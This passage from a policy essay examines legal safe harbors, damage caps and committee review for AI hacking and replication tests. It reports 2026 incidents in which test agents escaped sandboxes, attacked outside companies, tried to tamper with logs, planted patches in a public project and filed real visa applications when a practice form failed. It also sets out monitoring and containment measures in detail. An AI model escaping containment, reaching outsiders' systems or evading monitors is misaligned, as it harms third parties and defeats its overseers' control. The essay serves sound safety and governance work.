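HackerOne (2026) turned some of these ideas into standard terms on January 20. An organization that adopts its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor treats good-faith AI research as authorized, refrains from legal action, and exempts the researcher from some restrictions in its terms of service. It must also support her if third parties pursue claims "related to authorized research". That goes further than GitHub's offer, but the framework applies only to AI systems that the adopting organization owns or controls. It is debatable whether a break-in at an outside company is related to authorized research, since the developer authorized only the test. The required support might also be no more than a letter to the court.

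According to HackerOne, authorization may also help an organization show that a researcher's access was not a reportable data breach. The victim of an escape gave no authorization, so it can't make that argument.

### Laws that excuse research without the owner's consent

A legislature, unlike a company, can excuse someone who enters a computer without its owner's permission. Belgium did this in 2023 and kept the rule when it rewrote its cybersecurity law in 2024. A person may look for vulnerabilities in systems there without asking first, if she doesn't intend to defraud or harm anyone and does no more than she needs to confirm the flaw. She must send a first notice to the owner and the national cybersecurity center within 24 hours of finding it, and a full one within 72 hours. She can't publish without the center's agreement.

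Portugal published its own exemption on December 4, 2025. It covers acts done solely to identify vulnerabilities and strengthen security, according to ThaiCERT's *Portugal amends cybercrime law, allowing security researchers to legally test systems* (2025). The researcher must not seek economic advantage or violate personal data protections, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers* reports. The law also rules out several methods, including malware and password theft. The decree takes effect on April 3, 2026, according to Cruz Santos's *The new Portuguese Legal Regime on Cybersecurity* (2026).

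Germany's justice ministry published a draft law in November 2024 that would have made access lawful if the researcher intended to find and report a security gap and the access was necessary to do so. The governing coalition collapsed the same month, and parliament did not pass the draft before the February 2025 election.

Britain has not yet enacted the defense that Security Minister Dan Jarvis promised in December 2025. In May 2026 the government included reform of the Computer Misuse Act in a planned National Security Bill, according to CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign welcomes King’s Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act*. People briefed on the plans told The Record that the defense would cover only scanning of internet-facing systems, and that a researcher would have to stop as soon as she found a flaw. She would also have to be British, hold an accreditation that only about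 300 people have, and do the test herself. The plans did not address AI agents. If the final law keeps the requirement to test personally, it could exclude even a permitted scan by an agent that stays on its assigned target.

The US government has recently gone further than any of these laws, though for a different purpose. On August 12, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum directing agencies to authorize vetted companies to attack suspected foreign criminal hacking groups under federal oversight (Cooley, *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’*, 2026). So a government may be willing to permit entry into a stranger's computer, but it chooses the targets, or at least the kind of target. An evaluator whose agent has escaped can't say in advance whose computer the agent will enter.

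### One escape under eight instruments

Suppose a university evaluator tests a developer's model for hacking ability, with the developer's permission and in a sandbox she has checked. The model escapes through an unknown flaw, uses a stolen password to enter a bookseller's server and copies customer records. The evaluator finds out the next morning, stops the run and phones the bookseller. For each safe harbor, assume that the developer has adopted it or that the events took place in the country where it applies.

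| Instrument | Status | Who must honor it | Result for the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| US charging policy, 2022 | In force; the department can change it | Federal prosecutors | Little help: she was not testing the bookseller's security, and probably committed no federal crime anyway |
| Longpre and coauthors, 2024 | Proposal | Developers that adopt it | The developer can't sue her or close her account for good; the bookseller can sue |
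| Longpre and coauthors, 2025 | Proposal | Developers that adopt it | She can safely report what the model did; the bookseller can sue |
| HackerOne's AI framework | Available since January 2026 | Organizations that adopt it | The developer can't sue and may have to support her; the bookseller can sue |
| Belgian law | In force | Belgian authorities | Not covered: she was not looking for a flaw there, and copying records was unnecessary |
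| Portuguese law | In force | Portuguese authorities | Not covered: same problem of purpose, plus a stolen password and personal data |
| German draft, 2024 | Not passed before the 2025 election | Nobody | Would not cover her: she had no aim of finding and reporting a flaw |
| UK plans, 2026 | Announced | Nobody yet | Would not cover her: more than scanning, and an agent did it |

The private promises cover the evaluator's experiment but leave the bookseller free to sue. The Belgian and Portuguese laws don't require the bookseller's consent, but they excuse only people who entered a system on purpose to find its flaws. An evaluator who never meant to enter can't meet that condition, however careful she was. This seems strange, since she is less to blame than someone who broke in deliberately with good intentions. But these laws excuse the deliberate entry because it helps the owner learn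 about a flaw, and an escape may do that only by luck.

### What a safe harbor for escapes would need

A safe harbor for escapes would have to be a statute, because nobody can get promises from every computer owner in advance. Since the statute would take rights away from strangers, it should set strict conditions for the evaluator. Good intentions alone should not qualify her, because then anyone who deliberately released a worm could call it a test.

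Before the run, someone outside the team should approve the plan. Before each series of runs and after every change to the network, someone should also try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox and record the result. An honest belief that the sandbox is closed should not be enough, since Anthropic and Irregular both held that belief.

During the run, a person or an automatic system should watch for outside contact and be able to stop the agent. If staff continue a run after an alert about outside contact without finding and fixing the cause, the protection should end for that run.

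After the test, the evaluator should review her logs within a fixed time and notify victims and the authorities within 24 hours of discovering an escape. Finally, she should pay for the victim's cleanup, and show before the test that she has the money. One model is the August hacking program, which requires companies to put $1 million in escrow to join, according to TechRadar's *Trump signs memo calling for cyber privateers to conduct cyberattacks abroad*. That is far too much for a student project, but insurance or a guarantee from the university could serve instead.

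Legislators do not need to write the technical details themselves. In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during AI training (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). A statute could refer to standards like these and let the agencies update them.

None of the four organizations whose test agents attacked outsiders in 2026 would clearly have qualified for safe harbor, because three had open internet connections and OpenAI had mostly not been monitoring its research tests. Supporters could fairly reply that the conditions are meant to change what evaluators do before the next test.

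The penalty should also depend on which condition an evaluator breaks. If she loses all protection by notifying a victim an hour late, she has no reason to notify anyone after that. It would be better to reduce the protection for late notice and remove it entirely for concealment or for running an experiment without testing the sandbox.

### Immunity, a cap on damages or protected reports

Immunity from prosecution would add little for a careful evaluator today, since an unforeseen escape probably isn't a crime under the CFAA. Immunity would matter more if Congress passed something like the Hawley–Murphy bill, which sets a lower standard of fault. Even then, a well-drafted offense could simply exclude people who took the listed precautions.

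A cap on damages has a larger effect and a larger drawback. Suppose that, without a cap, an evaluator would have to pay for all the harm. In the earlier invented example, an attack would cost victims $6 million, and a $40,000 check of the sandbox reduced the chance of an attack from 2 percent to 0.5 percent.

| Rule | Expected payment without the check | Expected payment with the check | What the $40,000 check saves the evaluator |
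|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | $120,000 | $30,000 | $90,000 |
| $1 million cap for everyone | $20,000 | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| $1 million cap only for those who check | $120,000 | $5,000 | $115,000 |

When everyone's liability is capped, the evaluator saves money by skipping the check, as critics of liability limits predict. Restricting the cap to those who check gives her more reason to check than having no cap would.

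That works only for precautions on the list. Suppose that after the check, a further measure costing $10,000 would reduce the chance from 0.5 to 0.1 percent. It is worth taking because it prevents $24,000 of expected harm, but under the cap it saves the evaluator only $4,000, so she will skip it unless the law requires it. The best argument against a cap is that AI testing changes quickly, so a legislature's list would soon omit useful precautions.

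A cap also leaves the victim to bear the losses above it, $5 million in this example. One remedy is a common fund. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer, owned by the AI companies it insures, that would enforce standards and have members review one another's incidents. The companies would have a reason to watch each other, because one careless member would cost them all money. They would also share an interest in keeping the standards cheap to meet, so outsiders should have a say in setting them.

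Another remedy is a trade like the one in workers' compensation, where an injured worker gets a limited payment without proving that the employer was careless. An evaluator under the cap would pay cleanup costs up to the limit, whether or not the victim could prove negligence. Many victims might be better off, because a company in Hugging Face's position may recover nothing for staff time in a negligence case. A guaranteed $1 million could be worth more to it than an unlimited claim that it would probably lose.

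Protecting reports is the most modest choice. The victim can still bring every claim, and the evaluator is protected only from having her own report used against her. This option is also the closest to what the US government is considering.

### Washington's change of direction

In October 2026 the White House's AI task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm. According to Hoefer, this statement followed an incident in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode.

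The task force had changed its approach by November 12, when its officials urged agencies at a meeting to limit regulatory liability for at least 12 months, because the old thresholds for taking action might discourage companies from sharing information. This account, in 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), comes from one unnamed official.

A more detailed plan followed in December. Citing Bloomberg, 정 (2026) reports in *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진* that the administration intends to issue a presidential memorandum with a safe harbor for cyber reports. Agencies would have 12 months to find ways to limit liability for people and companies that voluntarily report flaws or incidents to the government, including incidents they have no duty to disclose. The plan builds on a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats in a prescribed way. An official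 stressed that companies would remain responsible for cleaning up and preventing a recurrence.

This division is sensible, but a memorandum can only guide how federal agencies use their discretion. It can't stop California's attorney general from using a company's admissions, as he did with OpenAI's figure of more than 80 incidents, or take away a victim's right to sue. The plan as described also rewards telling the government but includes nothing about telling the victim. An agency could fix that by protecting only people who have also notified every victim they know of.

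### Bessent's objection

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is the best-known opponent of special protection for AI companies. On September 15 he told a House committee that "creators are liable for what they build and generate", and that this was the best way to guarantee safety. He urged Congress not to give the labs "a blank check on liability", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026). A week later, *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) quoted him calling the Hugging Face attack the "responsibility of the OpenAI management".

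Bessent said the labs were asking for a liability exemption. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked only for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety between companies. But Bessent's worry had some basis, because FedScoop notes that OpenAI had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harms caused by AI.

Bessent's argument is persuasive against immunity and an unconditional cap, since both would weaken the incentive to take care. It is less persuasive against protecting reports, since the company still pays for what its agents did. It also assumes that victims can make the labs pay, which current law often prevents. Someone who shares his aim might therefore support making evaluators pay for cleanup without proof of fault, even with a high cap.

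Zephyr Teachout complains more broadly in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that the companies' proposals "all untether AI regulation from the law". Her examples include immunity from collusion laws and a regulator only for AI. A safe harbor for escapes would be less open to this criticism if it covered any self-spreading or autonomous experiment, including an ordinary laboratory worm, and left the general law in force for everyone who failed the conditions.

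### Large developers and independent evaluators

It makes no difference to the bookseller whether the agent came from OpenAI or a university office, which is a good reason to require the same sandbox test and equally prompt notice from everyone. An exemption for small groups would also tempt developers to send their riskiest tests to outside partners with little money.

But the same rules can affect large developers and independent evaluators very differently. A large developer can easily afford a review board, a night shift and an insurance policy. Britain's plans show how conditions that look neutral can exclude nearly everyone. They require an accreditation that about 0.4 percent of the country's cybersecurity workers hold, and critics told The Record that this would shut out academics, hobbyists and people at smaller firms. Independent evaluators are worth protecting because they have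 less reason than a developer to overlook bad results.

An outside evaluator also depends on the developer for information. She may not know that an earlier version of the model attacked strangers, so the developer should have to tell her before the test, and should bear the consequences if it doesn't.

Developers and independent evaluators should both get protection for prompt reports, and the fairest difference between them would be in who pays for the damage. Any cap on damages should be available only to independent evaluators. If a developer allowed the evaluator to test its model, the developer should cover the victim's losses above the cap. A large developer can spread the cost of an escape over its business, so it has little need for a cap. With an openly available model like Qwen, no developer has agreed to the test, so the evaluator would need insurance or a common fund to cover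 those losses. If she can't get either, she should probably run the experiment on machines with no physical connection to any other network.

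## Review of dangerous experiments before they run

Cornell investigated Morris's worm only after it had spread. A reviewer who read his plan beforehand might have asked how often copies would reach the same machine and how he meant to stop them. Biologists have had to answer questions like these before an experiment since the 1970s. Computer scientists have rarely had to, although nearly every American research university has an ethics board.

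### What an ethics board looks for

Congress required institutional review boards in 1974, after the press exposed a study in Tuskegee, Alabama, in which government doctors had left Black men's syphilis untreated for decades. The boards protect human subjects, whom the federal rules define as living people whom a researcher studies by interacting with them or using identifiable private information about them.

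A worm's victims rarely meet the definition of human subjects, because the researcher is studying how the program spreads and may collect no data about the people whose machines it slows. A review board can correctly answer that such a proposal isn't human-subjects research, and the researcher may mistake that answer for approval.

University ethics boards may not review an experiment that puts people at risk if it collects no data identifying them. Two universities' boards declined for this reason to review Encore, a 2015 system for measuring internet censorship. Sam Burnett and Nick Feamster had ordinary websites make visitors' browsers request pages that a government might be blocking. They didn't ask the visitors, some of whom might live in countries where requesting a banned page is risky. The conference that accepted the paper printed a statement of its own ethical concerns at the top.

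The federal rules mostly cover research that the government pays for or regulates. An AI company that funds its own hacking tests doesn't need a review board.

### The hypocrite commits

In August 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether someone could slip security flaws into the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers. Programmers called maintainers check every proposed change, or patch. Wu and Lu sent a few small patches under invented names. Each seemed to fix a minor bug but was meant to introduce a worse one, so they called the patches "hypocrite commits". They said they pointed out the flaw as soon as a maintainer approved a patch, before anyone could add it to Linux.

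Wu and Lu didn't consult the ethics board before the experiment, because they thought they were studying a process rather than people. After other researchers complained, they went to the board, which decided that the work was not human research and gave them an exemption letter. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading conference, accepted their paper.

The board's decision is hard to defend even under its narrow definition, since Wu and Lu had deceived particular people to see how they would react. But a better reading would still have left out Linux's users, so nobody had to consider what would happen to them if a correction arrived too late.

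In April 2021 another student in Lu's group sent patches that a senior maintainer, Greg Kroah-Hartman, believed were a new experiment. He banned contributions from the entire University of Minnesota, and developers rechecked more than 400 of its earlier patches, most of which were fine. The Linux Foundation's technical advisory board found that maintainers had rejected or ignored every faulty patch in the original experiment. Wu and Lu apologized and withdrew the paper.

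Someone could probably have prevented all this by asking, before the first e-mail was sent, who at Linux had agreed to the experiment. A few senior maintainers could have given permission and kept it secret from the rest, as managers do when they hire someone to send their staff fake phishing messages.

Five years later, an agent in AISI's test tried nearly the same thing on a public software project. No person had proposed it, so a reviewer would have found no deception in the plan. To foresee it, the reviewer would have had to ask what a capable agent might do with open internet access. Reviewing an AI test therefore means considering what the setup makes possible as well as what the researchers intend.

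### The Menlo Report and the conferences

The US Department of Homeland Security had published better guidance, the Menlo Report, in 2012. The report, by a group of computer scientists, lawyers and ethicists, recommends asking whether a study could harm anyone, including people who are not its subjects.

Three of the Menlo Report's four principles come from the Belmont Report of 1979, the basis of American medical research ethics. Respect for persons usually means informed consent, and the Menlo Report extends it to people whom a study affects without studying them, such as a router's owner. Beneficence means weighing likely harms against benefits and planning how to limit any harm that does occur. Justice means sharing burdens fairly, so a researcher shouldn't pick people merely because they are easy to reach, as Carna's creator did by choosing devices with default passwords. The fourth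 principle, respect for law and public interest, requires researchers to check what the law allows and to be open about their methods.

The Menlo Report has no legal force, but a researcher who follows its first principle can experiment only on machines whose owners have agreed. That would rule out most of the worms that people have released as studies or repairs.

Security conferences can put some pressure on researchers, who need to publish. The IEEE symposium set up a research ethics committee after the Minnesota affair. USENIX Security, another leading conference, has required an ethics section in every submission since 2025, and a university board's approval isn't enough to satisfy that requirement. These measures should influence a doctoral student planning a worm. But conference reviewers normally see an experiment only after it is over, and a developer testing an unreleased model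 may never submit a paper.

### How a biologist gets permission

In 1975 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, California, to agree on precautions for moving genes between organisms. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued its first guidelines the following year. An institution that takes NIH money for this kind of work must apply the guidelines to all such work, including privately funded projects.

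The researcher first looks up the organism's risk group. Group 1 organisms don't make healthy adults ill, while group 4 organisms cause serious disease that usually has no treatment. She then considers whether her changes could make the organism more dangerous and proposes a level of containment. Her plan goes to the institution's biosafety committee, which needs at least five members, two of them with no other connection to the institution.

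The committee assesses the risk itself and checks the laboratory, the procedures and the staff's training. For most work with disease-causing organisms, the researcher can't start until the committee approves. A few kinds of experiment also need NIH's permission, and many harmless ones are exempt. The institution generally has 30 days to report a serious problem to NIH, but it must report some exposures in high-containment laboratories immediately.

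The last column below applies the idea to AI tests. It is an illustration, not an existing standard.

| Level | Typical organism | Main containment | Comparable AI test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless laboratory *E. coli* | Open bench, basic hygiene | Written questions about hacking, with no tools |
| 2 | *Salmonella* | Restricted access; cabinets for work that creates spray | Simple coding tasks in a sandbox without internet access |
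| 3 | Tuberculosis bacteria | Inward airflow, two sets of doors | Hacking or replication test with filters off, two separate network barriers and live monitoring |
| 4 | Ebola virus | Sealed suits or cabinets in an isolated zone | Replication test of a model that has beaten a hardened sandbox, on machines with no outside connection |

Anthropic modeled its AI Safety Levels on biosafety levels in 2023, but the AI levels mainly concern how to secure and release a model rather than how to contain a particular test.

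Federal policy on the most dangerous pathogens has been less stable than this local review. In 2014 the government stopped funding some gain-of-function studies, which can make a pathogen more infectious or more deadly. It resumed funding under a special review in 2017 and published a broader policy in 2024. The day before that policy was to take effect in May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave his science office 120 days to write a replacement. The office missed the deadline. NIH meanwhile suspended dozens of projects, including tuberculosis studies that researchers defended as safe.

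Trump's order also called for a plan to oversee research that isn't federally funded, which the older rules mostly didn't cover. Since June 2025, NIH has also required biosafety committees to publish the minutes of their meetings, a less publicized change that AI companies could copy more easily.

### An agent looks for the way out

AI developers could adopt much of biosafety review directly by requiring approval before a test starts, putting outsiders on the committee and matching containment to risk. But engineers can estimate how often the gloves and filters that contain a virus will fail, while an AI agent may search for the weakest point in its containment and keep trying.

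OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox that its agents broke out of in July. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI laboratories can no longer guarantee containment with their current systems, and that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to solve the problem. A year-old inspection certificate is less reliable for a sandbox than for a biology laboratory, because a newer model may find a way out that an older one missed.

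A biosafety committee usually knows roughly how dangerous an organism is when it chooses the containment, but an AI committee has to choose before the model's capabilities have been tested. The sensible rule is to assume that the new model can do everything its predecessor did and somewhat more. AISI did the opposite when it left internet access on as models improved.

An evaluator has some advantages over a biologist. She can tell the model what is off limits, record every command and end all the runs at once. She can also use the model to test its own containment before the experiment.

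### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, assesses what new models can do and whether the safeguards are adequate, then advises the company's leaders. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security. OpenAI says on-call staff, not these bodies, advised continuing the test after the June 27 alert.

After the attack, OpenAI paused training of its latest models intended for release. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network control. Automated systems must monitor the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol in every training run or evaluation that involves tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also writing down who may stop a run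 and who may approve restarting it.

If this rule had applied on June 27 and OpenAI had classed the alert as severe, the responders would have had to pause the test because the alert was genuine. But the rule is slow compared with how fast an agent can act. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes, and they then have another 30 minutes to decide. In Anthropic's PyPI incident, 15 outside systems ran the malicious program in about an hour.

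*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the company's main new safeguard, a classifier that checks for attempts to probe or leave the sandbox, blocks the command before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models. It admits it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment.

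Before resuming those tests, Anthropic asked every organization that runs them with reduced safeguards to commit to several practices. By default, the sandbox may connect only to the model, and someone must verify this before every evaluation. The model must first try to break out of the sandbox, under close supervision and without internet access. The evaluator must confirm that each task can be solved, list the permitted targets and actions, and run a monitor that ends the exercise if the model goes outside that list.

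Boundaries must also be instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than statements that there is no internet access, because an instruction still applies if somebody has left a connection open.

These practices are the closest thing to an industry standard for isolating such tests, and they would probably have prevented Anthropic's own incidents. However, a company wrote them for its partners and can change them at any time.

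### Outside reviewers and the White House accord

METR reviews AI companies from outside, but mostly not before experiments run. It published a pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and a review of part of Anthropic's risk report in October. Such work examines a model or a company's argument about it, and nobody has to show METR the plan for a dangerous test before starting. After the Hugging Face attack, METR also called for companies to track incidents and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 cases of agents misbehaving.

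The US government also tests models. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has voluntary agreements with major developers to check models for national security risks before release (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). A presidential order of June 2026 built on this voluntary approach and expressly did not authorize "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance" (quoted in Michigan Public, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026). In September, advocacy groups were still asking the White House to publish its framework for reviewing models (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

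On September 29 Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a safety accord. The companies promised to work with independent auditors and to try to ensure that their systems do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, including internal controls, outside audits and scrutiny by company boards. An executive order that Trump issued the same day told federal agencies to call the technology "super intelligence" (The News International, *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'*, 2026) but did not address testing.

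Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the accord's terms as an instruction to the companies to police themselves. That is fair, since the accord is voluntary, but it now has deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 and set January dates for control standards and board reviews. Those standards could include rules for sandboxes. But an auditor who examines a company once a year won't see most tests before they run.

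*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, calls for legislation and proposes five principles for it. These include required testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with some voluntarily. An embedded evaluator might have seen the June 27 alert as it happened. But she may only be able to observe unless she can also stop a run or reach someone outside the company who can.

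### A replication test from proposal to approval

Suppose a nonprofit evaluator proposes 500 runs to test whether a developer's unreleased model can spread copies of Qwen through twelve machines with planted flaws. The review committee includes a network engineer, an evaluator from another group and a lawyer. The other two members come from a hospital and a web-hosting company, which an escape might harm. The model's predecessor never got out of a hardened sandbox, so the committee treats this as a level 3 test.

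The committee first asks how the result will be used. The developer says it will add safeguards before release unless the evaluator can show that the model succeeds in fewer than 5 percent of attempts. If none of *n* independent runs succeeds, the evaluator can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*, so 60 runs without a success would be enough. Five hundred would lower the limit to 0.6 percent without changing the decision. At the rate Anthropic observed, 500 runs would also carry about a 2 percent chance of an attack on outsiders, compared with about 0.25 percent for 60, so the committee allows 60.

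Proving that the machines are isolated takes the longest. The proposal describes machines with no internet access but includes a service for downloading software, the same kind of route that OpenAI's agents used. The committee has the evaluator install the software beforehand and remove the service. The only remaining connection is to the developer's servers, where the model runs, and the key for that connection stays outside the sandbox. An engineer who didn't build the network tries to reach the internet from each machine and records the results. The evaluator then puts the setup inside a second sandbox and tells the model to try to escape. The model finds a maintenance connection that the engineer missed, so the evaluator closes it and repeats both tests.

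The committee also wants each Qwen copy to shut down unless it receives a signal from the laboratory every ten minutes. This works even on a stranger's network because, unlike the worm at Xerox PARC, the copies don't need to receive a stop message. A capable agent might remove the check, so the committee treats it only as a backup.

The committee replaces the draft prompt's claim that the model has no internet access with an instruction to use only the twelve listed addresses, and to stop and report if the task seems impossible. The evaluator has to break into every machine by the planted route to show that the task is possible. A committee member looks up the scenario's fictional company and finds a real furniture shop with the same name, so the evaluator picks another name.

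Anyone on duty may stop a run, and the developer can cut off the model at any time. After any contact with an outside system, only the committee may approve a restart, and it must first read what went wrong and how the evaluator fixed it. The project's director may not approve the restart herself because she has promised the developer results by a certain date.

Equipment outside the sandbox ends a run if the agent tries to reach an unlisted address. A second AI model reads the agent's written reasoning, but the committee won't rely on that alone, because Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing group Apollo Research, told senators that one OpenAI model's reasoning was partly not in English and not fully understandable. At the same hearing, METR's president, Chris Painter, said that OpenAI's agents had tried to interfere with logs (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained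 AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*), so the evaluator stores its logs on a machine that the agents can't reach. With four runs at a time and a limit of three hours each, people have to watch for 45 hours, which a small team can manage in about a week.

The victim-contact plan names the person who will call victims, and a deputy. It includes telephone numbers for national cybersecurity agencies and large hosting companies, and a draft notice with blanks for the time and the accounts and files involved. Within 24 hours, the evaluator must notify any victim it can identify, even if it doesn't yet know how the agent got out.

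Finally, the committee divides duties between the developer and the evaluator. The developer must tell the evaluator about any earlier attempt by this model or related models to leave a sandbox. The evaluator is responsible for the network and must report any outside contact to the developer at once. Each checks the other's part and signs for it. The committee's approval covers 60 runs of one version of the model on one network, and it lapses if the version or the network changes.

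### Delay, capture and paperwork

A review like this might take three weeks, which is a long time for a company that releases a new model every few months. A developer in a hurry might drop the test and release a model it understands less well. But most of the work goes into the first setup, which later tests could reuse, adding only a new escape attempt and a short check of what has changed. Anthropic put its new practices in place and resumed outside hacking tests by the end of August, about a month after it disclosed its incidents. Committees should also exempt harmless tests, as biologists do, so that they have time to review the dangerous ones.

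Capture, in which companies gain influence over those who review them, is harder to prevent. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. Outside reviewers also depend on the companies for access. Fortune notes that OpenAI asked for the METR and Redwood investigation and limited the period it covered. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and withhold future access.

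That goes too far, since the investigators published plenty that embarrassed OpenAI. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Still, the reader is right that a company shouldn't be able to replace a reviewer it dislikes. An agency or a common fund could appoint and pay the committee. Publishing the committee's minutes, with security details removed, would let others see whether it ever refuses anything.

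A committee may also lack the necessary expertise. Few people understand both network security and the behavior of new models, and most of them work for the companies. Even experts miss problems, and Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms. A committee probably wouldn't have found the previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's package service.

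But most of the mistakes of 2026 were simpler than that. A competent network engineer could have found the open connection in Anthropic's tests. At AISI, a reviewer with no technical training could have asked why the prompt didn't tell agents to leave outsiders alone. At OpenAI, the committee could have asked why nobody was monitoring the agents.

After an escape, a company might also cite the signed approval form in court to argue that it had taken reasonable care. The court should give the form some weight if the committee was independent and the evaluator followed the plan. But the form shouldn't settle the question, just as industry custom didn't in *The T.J. Hooper*. Minnesota's exemption letter didn't protect the university from the ban, because the maintainers cared about what the researchers had done to them.

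Paperwork can also hurt a careless company, because a written warning it ignored is evidence of what it knew. Reviewers may start giving warnings by phone instead of in writing. A rule could make approval valid only if the file contains the committee's questions and the evaluator's answers. A file without questions would then protect no one, which would make it harder to keep warnings off the record.
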